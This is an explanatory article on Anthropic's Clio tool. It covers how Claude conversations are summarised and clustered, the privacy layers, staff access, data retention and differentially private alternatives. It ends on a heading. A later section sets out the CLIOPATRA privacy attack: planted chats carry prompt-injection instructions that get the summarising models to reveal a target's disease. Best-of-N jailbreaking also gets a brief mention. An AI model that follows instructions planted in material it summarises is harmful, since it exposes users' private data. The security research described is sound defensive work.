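# Anthropic's Clio system and the claim that "Anthropic reads your chats"

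## How Clio turns Claude conversations into topic summaries

Clio is a tool that Anthropic uses to find out what people do with its chatbot, Claude. Claude models summarise a large sample of conversations, the tool groups the summaries by topic, and analysts look at the topics and their sizes. Anthropic made Clio public on 12 December 2024 with a blog post and a paper, *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the design, the prompts and initial results. The name stands for "Claude insights and observations". By August 2026 Anthropic had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights.

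The paper's starting point is that AI companies hold detailed records of how people use their chatbots, while almost nobody else knows much about it. Companies have a commercial reason to keep usage figures to themselves, and people put sensitive personal and business matters into these chats. Reading the chats by hand is also repetitive and sometimes distressing, and no team could keep up with millions of messages a day. Clio is an attempt to identify the topics without anyone reading the chats. Anthropic's launch post, *Clio* (2024), compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for in aggregate.

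Many users suspect something less benign, which usually comes out as "Anthropic reads your chats". The writer Robin Sloan gave a careful version of the worry. After Anthropic described how it had caught a hacking campaign, Sloan (2025), in *Claude is listening*, pointed out that the company could narrate anyone's prompts to Claude Code, its programming tool, just as easily as the hackers'. Sloan's post is about stored logs and safety filters, and Clio does not come up in it. That is typical of the difficulty, because "reads" can mean at least six things:

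- Software processes the text. Claude has to do this to answer at all, and separate classifiers scan conversations for signs of harm.
- A model summarises the text. Clio does this to every conversation in its sample.
- Staff see topics in aggregate. This is what analysts get in research use, when Clio studies usage as a whole with all its privacy layers on. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page, employees get no access to raw conversations (the actual text) in this mode.
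- Staff read a raw conversation. By default employees cannot open chats from consumer accounts (Claude Free, Pro and Max), Anthropic states, but there are exceptions, among them enforcement of the Usage Policy, the company's rules on what Claude may be used for.
- Anthropic trains models on the text. In 2024 it did not do so by default. With Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company began asking consumer users to choose. Chats flagged for safety review are a separate case: Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) allows their use in training safety models whatever the user chose.
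- Outsiders see the text. Cox (2026), in *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data*, reported that Claude chats were turning up in Google results, where their owners may not have expected them. That is a matter of publicly reachable pages, and Clio has no part in it.

When Clio is used for research, a model summarises chats and staff look at topics. This is a separate issue from training and leaked links, though it has one indirect connection to training. Quoting an interview with the Clio team, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) reported in *Clio* on launch day that the team can look for topics where Claude refuses too often, then hire people to write new training examples on those topics and generate synthetic ones. These examples don't include the users' own conversations.

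### From conversation to map

A Clio run starts with a random sample. For the results in the 2024 paper, the team used only consumer accounts, not business ones. It sampled either conversations or Claude's replies. Sampling conversations gives short and long chats the same chance of being picked. Sampling replies, then keeping one entry per conversation, favours long chats because they contain more replies. An analyst can also narrow the sample first by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics.

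Next, Clio extracts facets. A facet is one question answered about each conversation. Ordinary code can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For the others, Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, receives the whole transcript along with a question such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Haiku is told to answer in English, in at most two sentences, without names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses or any proper nouns. It is also told to be specific about harmful or sensitive topics, because monitoring depends on it. Apart from the optional screening, this is the only stage where a model works from the raw conversation.

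To find similar summaries, Clio then turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in Clio) that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as the coordinates of a point, "Fix an error in my script" and "debug some code" are close together despite their different wording, and a request for a wedding toast is far away. Clio embeds the summary and not the chat, so which conversations count as similar depends on the question the summary answers. If that question is about the user's prompting style instead of the task, the same conversations fall into different groups.

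An old, simple algorithm called k-means divides these points into k groups, or clusters. It places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. This aims to minimise the total squared distance between points and their centres. The team sets k according to the sample size, and k can be many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues withheld the exact values because they could help abusers work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice. The algorithm assigns every conversation to exactly one cluster, with none left over, including the roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations that span several topics, an estimate from Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

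A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then summarizes each cluster with a title of at most ten words and a two-sentence description. It receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and, for contrast, the 50 summaries outside the cluster that are closest to its centre. Without the contrast set, dozens of neighbouring clusters might all get a title like "Help with code". Sonnet works only from Haiku's summaries, so it can't detect where they misrepresent a conversation.

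Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Claude also groups them into a hierarchy. It takes batches of about 40 related clusters, proposes broader categories for them, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best-fitting parent, and renames each parent to reflect the clusters assigned to it. The number of clusters shrinks by about the same factor at each level, so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 at the base and 10 at the top has about 100 in the middle. Analysts can view the hierarchy as a tree or as a flat map with related clusters near each other. They can also colour the map by another facet to see, for instance, where Claude refuses most often.

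### The four privacy layers

Tamkin and colleagues count four layers of protection in this process. They define private information to include anything that would identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

| Layer | Where it acts | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation summary | Facet extraction | The prompt tells Haiku to leave out private information |
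| Aggregation threshold | After clustering | Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or too few conversations |
| Cluster summary | Naming of clusters | Instructions tell Sonnet, again, to leave out private information |
| Privacy auditor | Before analysts see the clusters | Sonnet scores each title and description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes clusters with private information |

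Three of the four privacy layers depend on a language model following instructions. Only the aggregation threshold is a hard rule, and the paper does not give its value. Willison wrote that the goal was for no cluster to represent fewer than 1,000 users, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's cost estimate, where the average cluster holds 100 conversations. The cluster summary prompt in the paper's appendix contains no instruction about privacy, only a slot for extra criteria, so perhaps the instruction goes there.

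These safeguards don't provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Differential privacy, the best-known guarantee of that kind, puts a provable limit on how much any one person's data can change the output. Tamkin and colleagues considered it hard to apply to a system that outputs free text, and instead stacked imperfect layers and measured what got through. *Urania* (2025), which proposes an alternative with formal guarantees, describes this approach as heuristic. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz defeated all the layers at once in a local copy of the system. Anthropic applies the full set of layers only when it uses Clio for research. When it uses Clio to find accounts that break its rules, it switches off the thresholds and the auditor.

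### One message, followed through

The paper illustrates the process with messages from WildChat, a public dataset of about one million chatbot conversations. In one message, a user asks why their crew in "roblox jailbreak", a cops-and-robbers video game, would want to play ranked three-a-side matches when the top crews are online rather than when they aren't. The user asks the chatbot to skip generic points about improving one's skills.

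The model's summary describes a request for reasons, other than improving skill, why a crew "in the game Jailbreak" might want ranked matches against top crews. Clio put this in a base cluster titled "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", which falls under "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies" at the middle level and "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment" at the top level.

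The first step kept the name of the game, although the prompt forbids proper nouns. This is harmless here because Jailbreak has a great many players, but it shows why the designers did not rely on that instruction alone. The base cluster leaves out the name. The top-level titles also lose most of the meaning, so they are much less informative than the base clusters. A reader could not tell from "diverse media content" that a player had asked about match timing. Other top-level titles are even vaguer. "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" covers both a question about epistemology and one about saving memory on a graphics processor.

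### What a run costs, and what the first big one found

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, assuming an average length of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Running Haiku over the conversations accounts for $45.00, the cluster summaries for $3.75, and the hierarchy for six cents. Nearly all of the cost scales with the size of the sample, so a million conversations would cost about $488 at 2024 prices. The estimate covers one summary per conversation and leaves out the privacy auditor, which should add little because it scores clusters, not individual chats. Each conversation costs about a twentieth of a cent to process, so money does not limit how much of its traffic Anthropic could summarise.

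The paper's main study covered a million conversations from 17 to 24 October 2024. The largest category was web and mobile app development, at 10.4%. Clio also found thousands of small clusters, including dream interpretation, crossword hints, and counting the r's in "strawberry", which chatbots of the time were known for getting wrong.

Anthropic still runs studies like this. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) drew on 250,000 conversations from a single week and reported that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations. That is at most about 25 conversations in the sample, so a handful of misjudged chats would noticeably change the figure.

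### How accurate the topics are

The 2024 paper's main accuracy figure, 94%, comes from artificial data. The team listed 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower topics within each and write conversations about them. This produced 19,476 chats in 15 languages, each with a known category. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without seeing the categories. The team then gave it the list and had it assign each cluster to a category. The assigned category was correct for 94% of the chats, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy varied little by language, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

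On a second set of 19,488 "concerning" chats, covering subjects such as drug manufacture and extremism, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the 18 categories and partly to Claude's reluctance to engage with such material, which also made the artificial chats worse. Both explanations are plausible, but accuracy was lower on the kind of content where a wrong label matters most.

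I would expect real conversations to be harder than either set.

Real conversations wander between subjects, and no one has sorted them into 20 categories beforehand, so the team also checked Clio's results on real chats. Human reviewers read 200 conversations with the metadata removed, half of them random and half flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The errors came mainly from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. The team also reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

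In August 2026 Anthropic published guidance on reading Clio's output for three outside research groups that had used the tool in a pilot programme. Anthropic was more open there about what can go wrong than in the 2024 paper. It warned that cluster labels sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the prompts slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and partly because Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. Clio can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence". If a facet is set up to extract what went wrong in each conversation, and "nothing" isn't an allowed answer, Claude will report a problem in every conversation.

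The published accuracy figures come from 2024 tests of facets about a conversation's topic. Nobody had validated facets that ask Claude to judge its own behaviour or the user's emotional state, so Anthropic's guidance told researchers not to cite those figures for them. Researchers also need to be careful with cluster sizes, because two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. To measure how common something is, the company recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and using the open-ended clusters only to see what each category contains.

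Some of these errors are hard to catch because of the privacy design. If a badly worded question puts conversations into misleading categories, a researcher who cannot open the conversations may never find out. The outside groups first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. But WildChat leans towards casual and creative chats, and Anthropic found that some questions that had worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. It removed one facet from the Oxford group's results because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

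## When Anthropic staff can read individual conversations

Some of Anthropic's enforcement staff can open the conversations behind a Clio cluster, though researchers who use Clio cannot. When staff use Clio for safety work, they can link the results back to individual accounts, and the aggregation threshold and the privacy auditor are off because they would hinder investigations. If three accounts were reselling access to Claude, the threshold might discard the cluster that exposed them, and the auditor might remove it because its description named their business.

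According to Tamkin and colleagues, Clio processes raw conversations inside a restricted computing environment, and only the clusters leave it. A small number of authorised staff can enter that environment and open the individual records in a cluster. The interface has a feature called "traces", which links a cluster to representative examples. Analysts can use it on public or synthetic data. Anthropic reserves its use on users' chats for employees with an authorised business need, such as members of Trust and Safety, the team that enforces the Usage Policy. Anthropic calls the safety tool "a different version of Clio" on its help page.

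Anthropic also runs Clio on more traffic for safety purposes than for its published usage studies. Safety runs cover consumer accounts and a subset of first-party API traffic, meaning requests that developers and businesses send through Anthropic's own programming interface. A business's chats may therefore be part of a safety run even if they never appear in the published studies. Anthropic excludes certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which it does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer.

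Research findings can also reach Anthropic's Safeguards team, which handles enforcement. In its account of the 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic said that when a research run finds a category of rule-breaking conversations, its standard practice is to share the aggregated data with that team. The team receives topics and percentages, not the chats themselves, but a safety run on the same topic could then find the accounts.

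### Three groups of banned accounts

The 2024 paper describes three cases in which a Clio cluster led to bans. In one, from late September 2024, Clio grouped a large number of conversations from many accounts, all asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the Usage Policy. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and coordinated to produce spam, and removed them.

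In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. The Usage Policy prohibits such content, but Anthropic generally does not ban an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. The remaining case began with heavy traffic from several accounts, whose owners turned out to be reselling access to Claude without permission.

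The spam case is the best argument for grouping conversations, since a request for keywords contains nothing that a filter checking one chat at a time would flag. Clio also groups conversations by meaning, so it caught several attempts that simple text matching would have missed because of their format. But Tamkin and colleagues do not say how many accounts were involved or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, so the cases show that the method can work but not how often it does. The cases are also not evidence that Clio uncovered the hacking campaign Sloan wrote about, because Anthropic also finds accounts through classifiers that scan conversations directly.

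In all three cases, Trust and Safety staff authorized to read flagged conversations reviewed the cluster. Anthropic did not let the software ban anyone based on a cluster alone, because clusters can include conversations that don't belong. If about 3% of the conversations in a cluster don't clearly belong there, an automatic ban based on a cluster of 1,000 could affect the people behind 30 unrelated conversations. The team wrote that it does "not currently" take automated action "solely" on clusters, which leaves room for a change of policy or for automatic action that combines a cluster with another signal. Human review also reduces users' privacy, because staff read their chats to prevent wrongful bans.

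### The 2024 US election

Anthropic also uses Clio when it doesn't know what it is looking for. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had used a computer, and took action against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues give the most detail about the monitoring before that year's US general election.

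Claude 3 Haiku first screened a sample of conversations, answering yes or no to whether each one related to US politics, voting, democratic participation or the election, "even if only loosely". Clio then clustered the conversations that got a yes, and Trust and Safety staff looked through the clusters for harms they had not anticipated. Many were benign, such as explanations of the US political system and help with academic data analysis. Staff selected some others for a closer look. In the launch post, Tamkin and colleagues give "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails" as an example of a cluster title that would point to a violation.

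For a closer look, Anthropic often ran Clio again. Staff then read some of the conversations, in what the paper calls "limited manual review", and Anthropic removed accounts where they found violations. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. The Usage Policy at the time banned this, but it was very different from the disinformation campaigns that motivated the monitoring.

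The process began with a very large set of chats, but staff apparently read few of them. If someone had asked Claude how to register to vote, their chat would have passed the screen, and a model would have summarised it in a run whose results staff could link to accounts. Staff would have had little reason to open that chat. The paper gives no number for "limited", so the number of chats they did open is unknown.

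### CVs, paladins and other false alarms

Anthropic's classifiers automatically flag suspected violations, and a flag can lead to human review, so a wrong flag can compromise a user's privacy. To find out where the classifiers went wrong, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a concern score to each of 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from 31 October to 13 November 2024. The scores ranged from 1 for a harmless chat, such as one about favourite books, to 5 for something like an explicit threat of violence. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

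The two measures had a correlation of r = 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. That is fairly good agreement, but it is between cluster averages, which smooth out disagreements about single chats, so agreement chat by chat may well be lower. The team also treated the concern score as the correct answer, although it is one model's opinion. There was some support for this, because when people ranked the 200 conversations from the summary check by potential harm, their ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with Claude's. But half of those conversations came from the flagged pile, and a sample with that many extreme cases tends to raise the correlation.

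In the clusters where the measures diverged, the classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because the personal details in a CV make the request look like an attempt to track someone. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and networking, chats about choosing a profile picture, and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics, which give precise figures for the damage done by weapons and spells.

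The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. Even when the classifiers missed a conversation, Claude may have refused the user's request.

The wrongly flagged CVs are the worst of these errors for privacy, because a CV typically contains a name, contact details and a work history, and a wrong flag makes it more likely that a stranger will read them. Tamkin and colleagues do not report whether anyone read these CVs. They present the comparison as a way to make the classifiers flag harmless content less often. If it worked, this use of Clio would have reduced the number of innocent chats that reviewers had reason to open.

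### Reading chats to check Clio

People also read conversations to test Clio. Reviewers compared 200 raw chats with Claude's summaries, and 100 of those chats were a random sample from Free and Pro accounts.

In a footnote, Tamkin and colleagues explain that a small number of employees can access conversation data for limited purposes, "such as enforcing our Usage Policy or auditing safety infrastructure". Anthropic staff have also read a hundred chats that nobody suspected of anything, to check a summariser on real conversations. That is very few for a service of Claude's size, and it is hard to see how else one could do this check.

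### Access rules outside Clio

Most of the rules on who can read a chat apply whether or not Clio is involved. Anthropic says its staff have no access to consumer chats by default, with two exceptions. Staff may see a chat if the user agrees to share it when giving feedback. Designated members of Trust and Safety may also see a chat on a need-to-know basis to enforce the Usage Policy.

Anthropic may store an entire conversation when someone clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a single reply, according to the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, has compared this policy with the previous version.

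The list of two exceptions also looks incomplete. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, a small number of staff involved in model training have access to the chats of users who allow training, and the company removes the link to the user's ID "before any review". Staff may therefore look at these chats even if no classifier has flagged them and the user has sent no feedback. De-linking removes the email address attached to a chat, but a name or diagnosis that the user typed remains unless Anthropic's tools for filtering or obscuring sensitive data catch it. Incognito chats are exempt from training whatever the user's setting.

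The 100 random chats read in the 2024 test are also hard to fit into the exceptions on the current consumer page. Checking a summariser is not feedback, and it counts as enforcing the Usage Policy only on a broad reading. The 2024 footnote was broader than the current page because it mentioned auditing.

How long Anthropic stores a chat determines how long anyone there could read it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives these periods for consumer accounts:

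| Kind of conversation | How long Anthropic keeps it |
| --- | --- |
| The user deletes it | Up to 30 days more in back-end storage |
| The user allows training | Up to 5 years, de-identified, in the training pipeline |
| Safety systems flag it as a violation | Up to 2 years for the text, up to 7 years for the classification scores |
| The user sends it with feedback | 5 years |

Anthropic reserves the right to keep any chat longer to comply with the law, resolve disputes, or combat violations of its Usage Policy.

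Anthropic states that it keeps flagged chats from business customers for the same periods. These periods can apply even to customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose flagged prompts and responses the company may keep for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. In practice, a flag can affect how long a chat is kept more than the type of account does. This is also why the accuracy of the classifiers matters to people who have done nothing wrong.

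The July 2026 policy also allows Anthropic to share personal data with law enforcement and other authorities if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary, for example to comply with the law or to prevent serious harm to someone. According to ConductAtlas, a revision that took effect on 10 September 2026 mainly changed the disclosures for residents of Korea.

### The 30-day rule for Mythos-class models

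Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required every prompt and output from its most capable models, the Mythos class, to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. The class includes Claude Mythos 5, open only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same underlying model with additional safeguards. The change affected business customers that had zero retention. It did not affect consumer accounts, whose chats Anthropic already stored.

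The company's reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic made much the same argument for Clio in 2024, although the rule does not mention the tool.

By default, no employee can read stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can access them through a controlled process, for example after a conversation is flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each access. On its page about consumer accounts, Anthropic promises strict access controls but doesn't mention such a log.

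Many businesses objected to the rule. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) reported that it had prompted companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models, and that Anthropic was backing away from it. The headline overstates the retreat. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default minimum for all six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both added on 9 November. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models, but not the Mythos models, with zero retention for their own internal business applications.

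The longer-term replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system Anthropic described in September 2026 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and planned to introduce in phases from that autumn. Customers can choose to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search the traffic for signs of serious misuse, but the flags go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Consumer accounts have no equivalent, so if a classifier flags a chat on a Free or Pro account, Anthropic staff may open it.

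## Tests of Clio's privacy protections, and an attack on them

Before making Clio public, Anthropic measured how much private information got past its privacy protections in research use. Tamkin and colleagues had the privacy auditor score text from three stages of a run on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, using its five-point scale, where 5 is the safest. They counted a 1 or a 2 as private. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, as did about 1.5% of Haiku's summaries. Almost all the cluster summaries scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

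That works out to about 500 chats with private information and about 75 summaries that still contained some. The instruction telling Haiku to leave such details out therefore failed for roughly one in seven of the chats that contained them. By the auditor's scores, Sonnet's descriptions of whole clusters contained no private information.

### What a result of zero can show

The final score covers clusters, which were far fewer than the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues do not give the number of clusters, but at 100 conversations per cluster, the average in their cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would make about 50. A statistical rule of thumb is that if n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 6% for 50 clusters.

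The paper's table of runs, however, lists 25,000 conversations for "Privacy Benchmarking", not 5,000. The team may have run Clio on 25,000 and scored a fifth of them, but the paper gives no explanation. If there were 250 clusters, the upper limit drops to 1.2%. A run on a million conversations would have about 10,000 clusters at the same average size, so even 1.2% would mean 120 clusters with private information. The true rate may well be far lower, but the test was too small to show it.

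The auditor that judged the results was the same model that serves as Clio's last privacy layer. To check it, the team gave it 1,237 cluster descriptions, 630 of them with private information, and it classified 98% correctly. The paper does not separate the roughly 25 mistakes into missed leaks and false alarms. The team made the private examples by inserting fictional details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into clean descriptions. The auditor evidently spots leaks of that kind well, but the 1.5% figure for summaries is less certain because it is smaller than the auditor's error rate.

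The scale measures how few people a text could be about, so a very sensitive text can still score 5. One example in the auditor's prompt is a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts, with 5 as the correct score. That score makes sense if the reader can't connect the text to a person, which is safe to assume of most readers but not all.

Planting known strings in conversations and searching the output for them avoids relying on a model's judgement. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, did this with 3,000 synthetic conversations, 60% of which contained made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings. A simple stand-in for Clio clustered the conversations by vocabulary and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any (96.2%), but only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked, because each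 description quoted very little.

Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and ran a filter over the remaining descriptions. Leaks fell to zero, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. But the filter included patterns written to match the planted strings, so zero leaks was almost guaranteed. The 96.2% figure doesn't apply to Clio, because Sonnet describes clusters from Haiku's summaries and never quotes the chats. The figure is mainly a good argument for designing Clio this way.

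### Why there is no formal guarantee, and what one costs

Tamkin and colleagues relied on tests because Clio's output is free text. With a count, one can calculate how much a single person could change the result and add enough random noise to hide the change. There is no comparable calculation for a sentence that a model writes. One unusual chat might leave a cluster's title unchanged or add a diagnosis to it. The aggregation threshold ensures that a cluster has many members, but the description could still mention a detail that only one of them supplied. As *Urania* points out, protections that depend on how a model follows its prompt may not hold for the model's next version.

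Differential privacy does not depend on how a model behaves. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A randomised system M is differentially private if, for every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, an output can be at most about 11% more likely with someone's chat in the data than without it. If ε is 5 and δ is still zero, it can be up to about 148 times as likely. This limit holds no matter what the reader of the output already knows.

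A team at Google Research built Urania, which applies this to conversation summaries. Urania summarises and clusters chats much as Clio does, but adds noise when placing the cluster centres and when counting each cluster's members. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the cluster's title using only the most common keywords. A name that occurs in one chat cannot get into the title, even if every model fails to follow its instructions.

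The team ran Urania and a simplified, non-private copy of Clio on a public dataset of about a million chatbot conversations, then checked how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. Each total for ε below is the sum of the settings for each stage.

| Total ε | Topics also found by Urania |
| --- | --- |
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest of the four private settings to 300 at the strictest, which still allows that factor of 148. The titles also became vaguer. For a chat about extracting the last character of a file with a command-line script, the Clio copy produced "Scripting and Command-Line Task Automation Requests", and Urania produced "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources". A chat asking whether the chatbot spoke Russian ended up under "AI-Powered Applications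 and Open Source Technology". A model comparing the two sets of summaries chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but the team suspected that the lost detail would bother people more than it did the model.

These results made formal guarantees seem impractical for a tool meant to find small, unexpected topics, but more recent work is more encouraging. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania on 2.1 million real conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot, at a total ε of at most 0.04. With that limit, one chat can make any output at most about 4% more likely. They still got roughly 800 clusters, some of them specific, such as "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing". Random sampling helps because a chat that probably isn't in the sample is easier to protect. However, the study covered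 only image requests in five broad categories, and it didn't include a non-private run that would show which topics were missing.

Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so someone with 100 chats in the pool has a combined ε of up to 4. At that level, their chats could change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 55. *SHIP* (2026), by other researchers, compares several methods with formal guarantees and describes Urania as a differentially private version of Clio.

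### Outside researchers and an outside audit

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own Clio studies. Anthropic chose Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each received aggregate results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code. All the conversations came from consumer accounts, and METR's came only from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

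The researchers saw cluster descriptions and percentages, never raw conversations. They could publish results that Anthropic disliked, although the company could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that would help people break its rules. Researchers at Stanford found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. People did this most when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law and money, where a leak could do serious damage.

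Anthropic staff read every cluster description before handing anything over. They altered or removed 1.9% of Stanford's clusters, 3.3% of Oxford's and 1.8% of METR's, in some cases because the descriptions showed how users had got around Claude's safeguards. The company then released the same results to the public, so anyone can now search them for traces of a particular person.

To test whether such a search could succeed, Anthropic gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London. They had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits with more available, and a document describing the harms to look for. The harms included linking a named person to a chat, inferring a sensitive fact about someone identifiable, and exposing a small group or an organisation's unannounced plans.

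The Imperial team re-identified nobody, but it linked one cluster with high confidence to a popular open-source project, because the description had kept phrases unique to that software. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since the link identified a tool, not its users, but it planned to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially" and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording. The finding is mild, but it shows that wording from the source material can get through all four layers and a human check.

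This is better evidence than the 2024 test in one respect, because people were actively trying to identify users. But they worked with clusters that Anthropic staff had already reviewed by hand, so the result is weaker evidence of how Clio would do without that review. The audit also covered only what outsiders could learn from published results. Anthropic's threat model excludes its handling of user data in general and its internal use of Clio, including safety use, where authorised staff can open the chats.

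Under its threat model, Anthropic also accepts a gap in the aggregation threshold. If Anthropic publishes that 70% of a 100-conversation cluster showed "low" frustration and 29% "medium", a reader can work out that one conversation was "high", even though Clio suppressed that category for being too small. Anthropic treats this as a problem only if it helps expose someone.

The threat model excludes an attacker who plants conversations in the data. Anthropic accepts that this attack could work but judges the effort "far out of proportion to the reward".

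### The CLIOPATRA attack

CLIOPATRA works by planting conversations. Annamalai and two colleagues first published the attack in March 2026, and a revised version of the paper is to appear at NeurIPS 2026, a machine learning conference. One of the colleagues, Peter Kairouz of Google Research, also worked on Urania, so he has a stake in the comparison between the two approaches.

The researchers built their local copy of Clio from the published prompts, using Claude 3 Haiku to write the summaries and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to describe the clusters. They combined 1,000 chats from WildChat with synthetic medical chats, each mentioning a patient's age, gender, symptoms and a disease from the patient's history. They then attacked 100 of the medical chats one at a time. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease.

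The attacker plants chats that resemble what the target probably wrote, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster. The planted chats also contain instructions for the models that will process them (prompt injection). If the attack works, the description of the cluster includes the target's medical history. The aggregation threshold offers little protection, because it counts accounts and conversations, and one person can create many of both.

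The first layer was weak even before anyone planted anything. Haiku's summaries kept the disease in 49% of the target chats, the gender in 53%, the symptoms in 27% and the age in 22%. Haiku's prompt forbids names, locations and contact details but doesn't mention diagnoses, so these summaries did not clearly violate it. The auditor would not normally count a disease mentioned without a person's name as private either, which helps explain the contrast with Anthropic's 1.5%.

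With the Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of targets. An attacker who had Claude guess from the same three facts, without seeing Clio's output, was right for 22%. The gap depends on how good the guesser is. When Annamalai and colleagues gave the guesser worked examples, it was right for 36% of targets. A simpler version of the attack, which searches the descriptions for keywords, rose from 34% to 44%, so its advantage over guessing shrank from 12 points to 8.

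Those success rates include lucky guesses, because the attacker guesses when Clio's output doesn't help. A more cautious attacker answers only when a cluster description visibly matches the target. This attacker gave no answer for 83 of the 100 targets and was right about all the other 17, while plain guessing got about 4 of those 17. Although 17 is a small number, the cautious attacker is more worrying, because someone who knows when an answer is reliable can do much more harm than someone who is right somewhat more often than chance.

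The paper also gives a figure of "up to 65%", which appears to come from a copy of Clio running on Alibaba's Qwen 3 models rather than on Claude. In that test, the cautious attacker answered for 65 targets and got one wrong. The equivalent figure for Claude is 17%.

The attack weakens as the dataset grows because, with more chats to group, k-means is less likely to put the target's chat with the planted ones. When the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one, the cautious version recovered the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. It made no mistakes at the largest size, but that 2% was two of the 100 people targeted, not 2% of everyone in the dataset. Anthropic's pilot used 250,000 conversations per study and its 2024 study used a million, and nobody has published a test at those sizes.

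### Why the auditor missed the leaks

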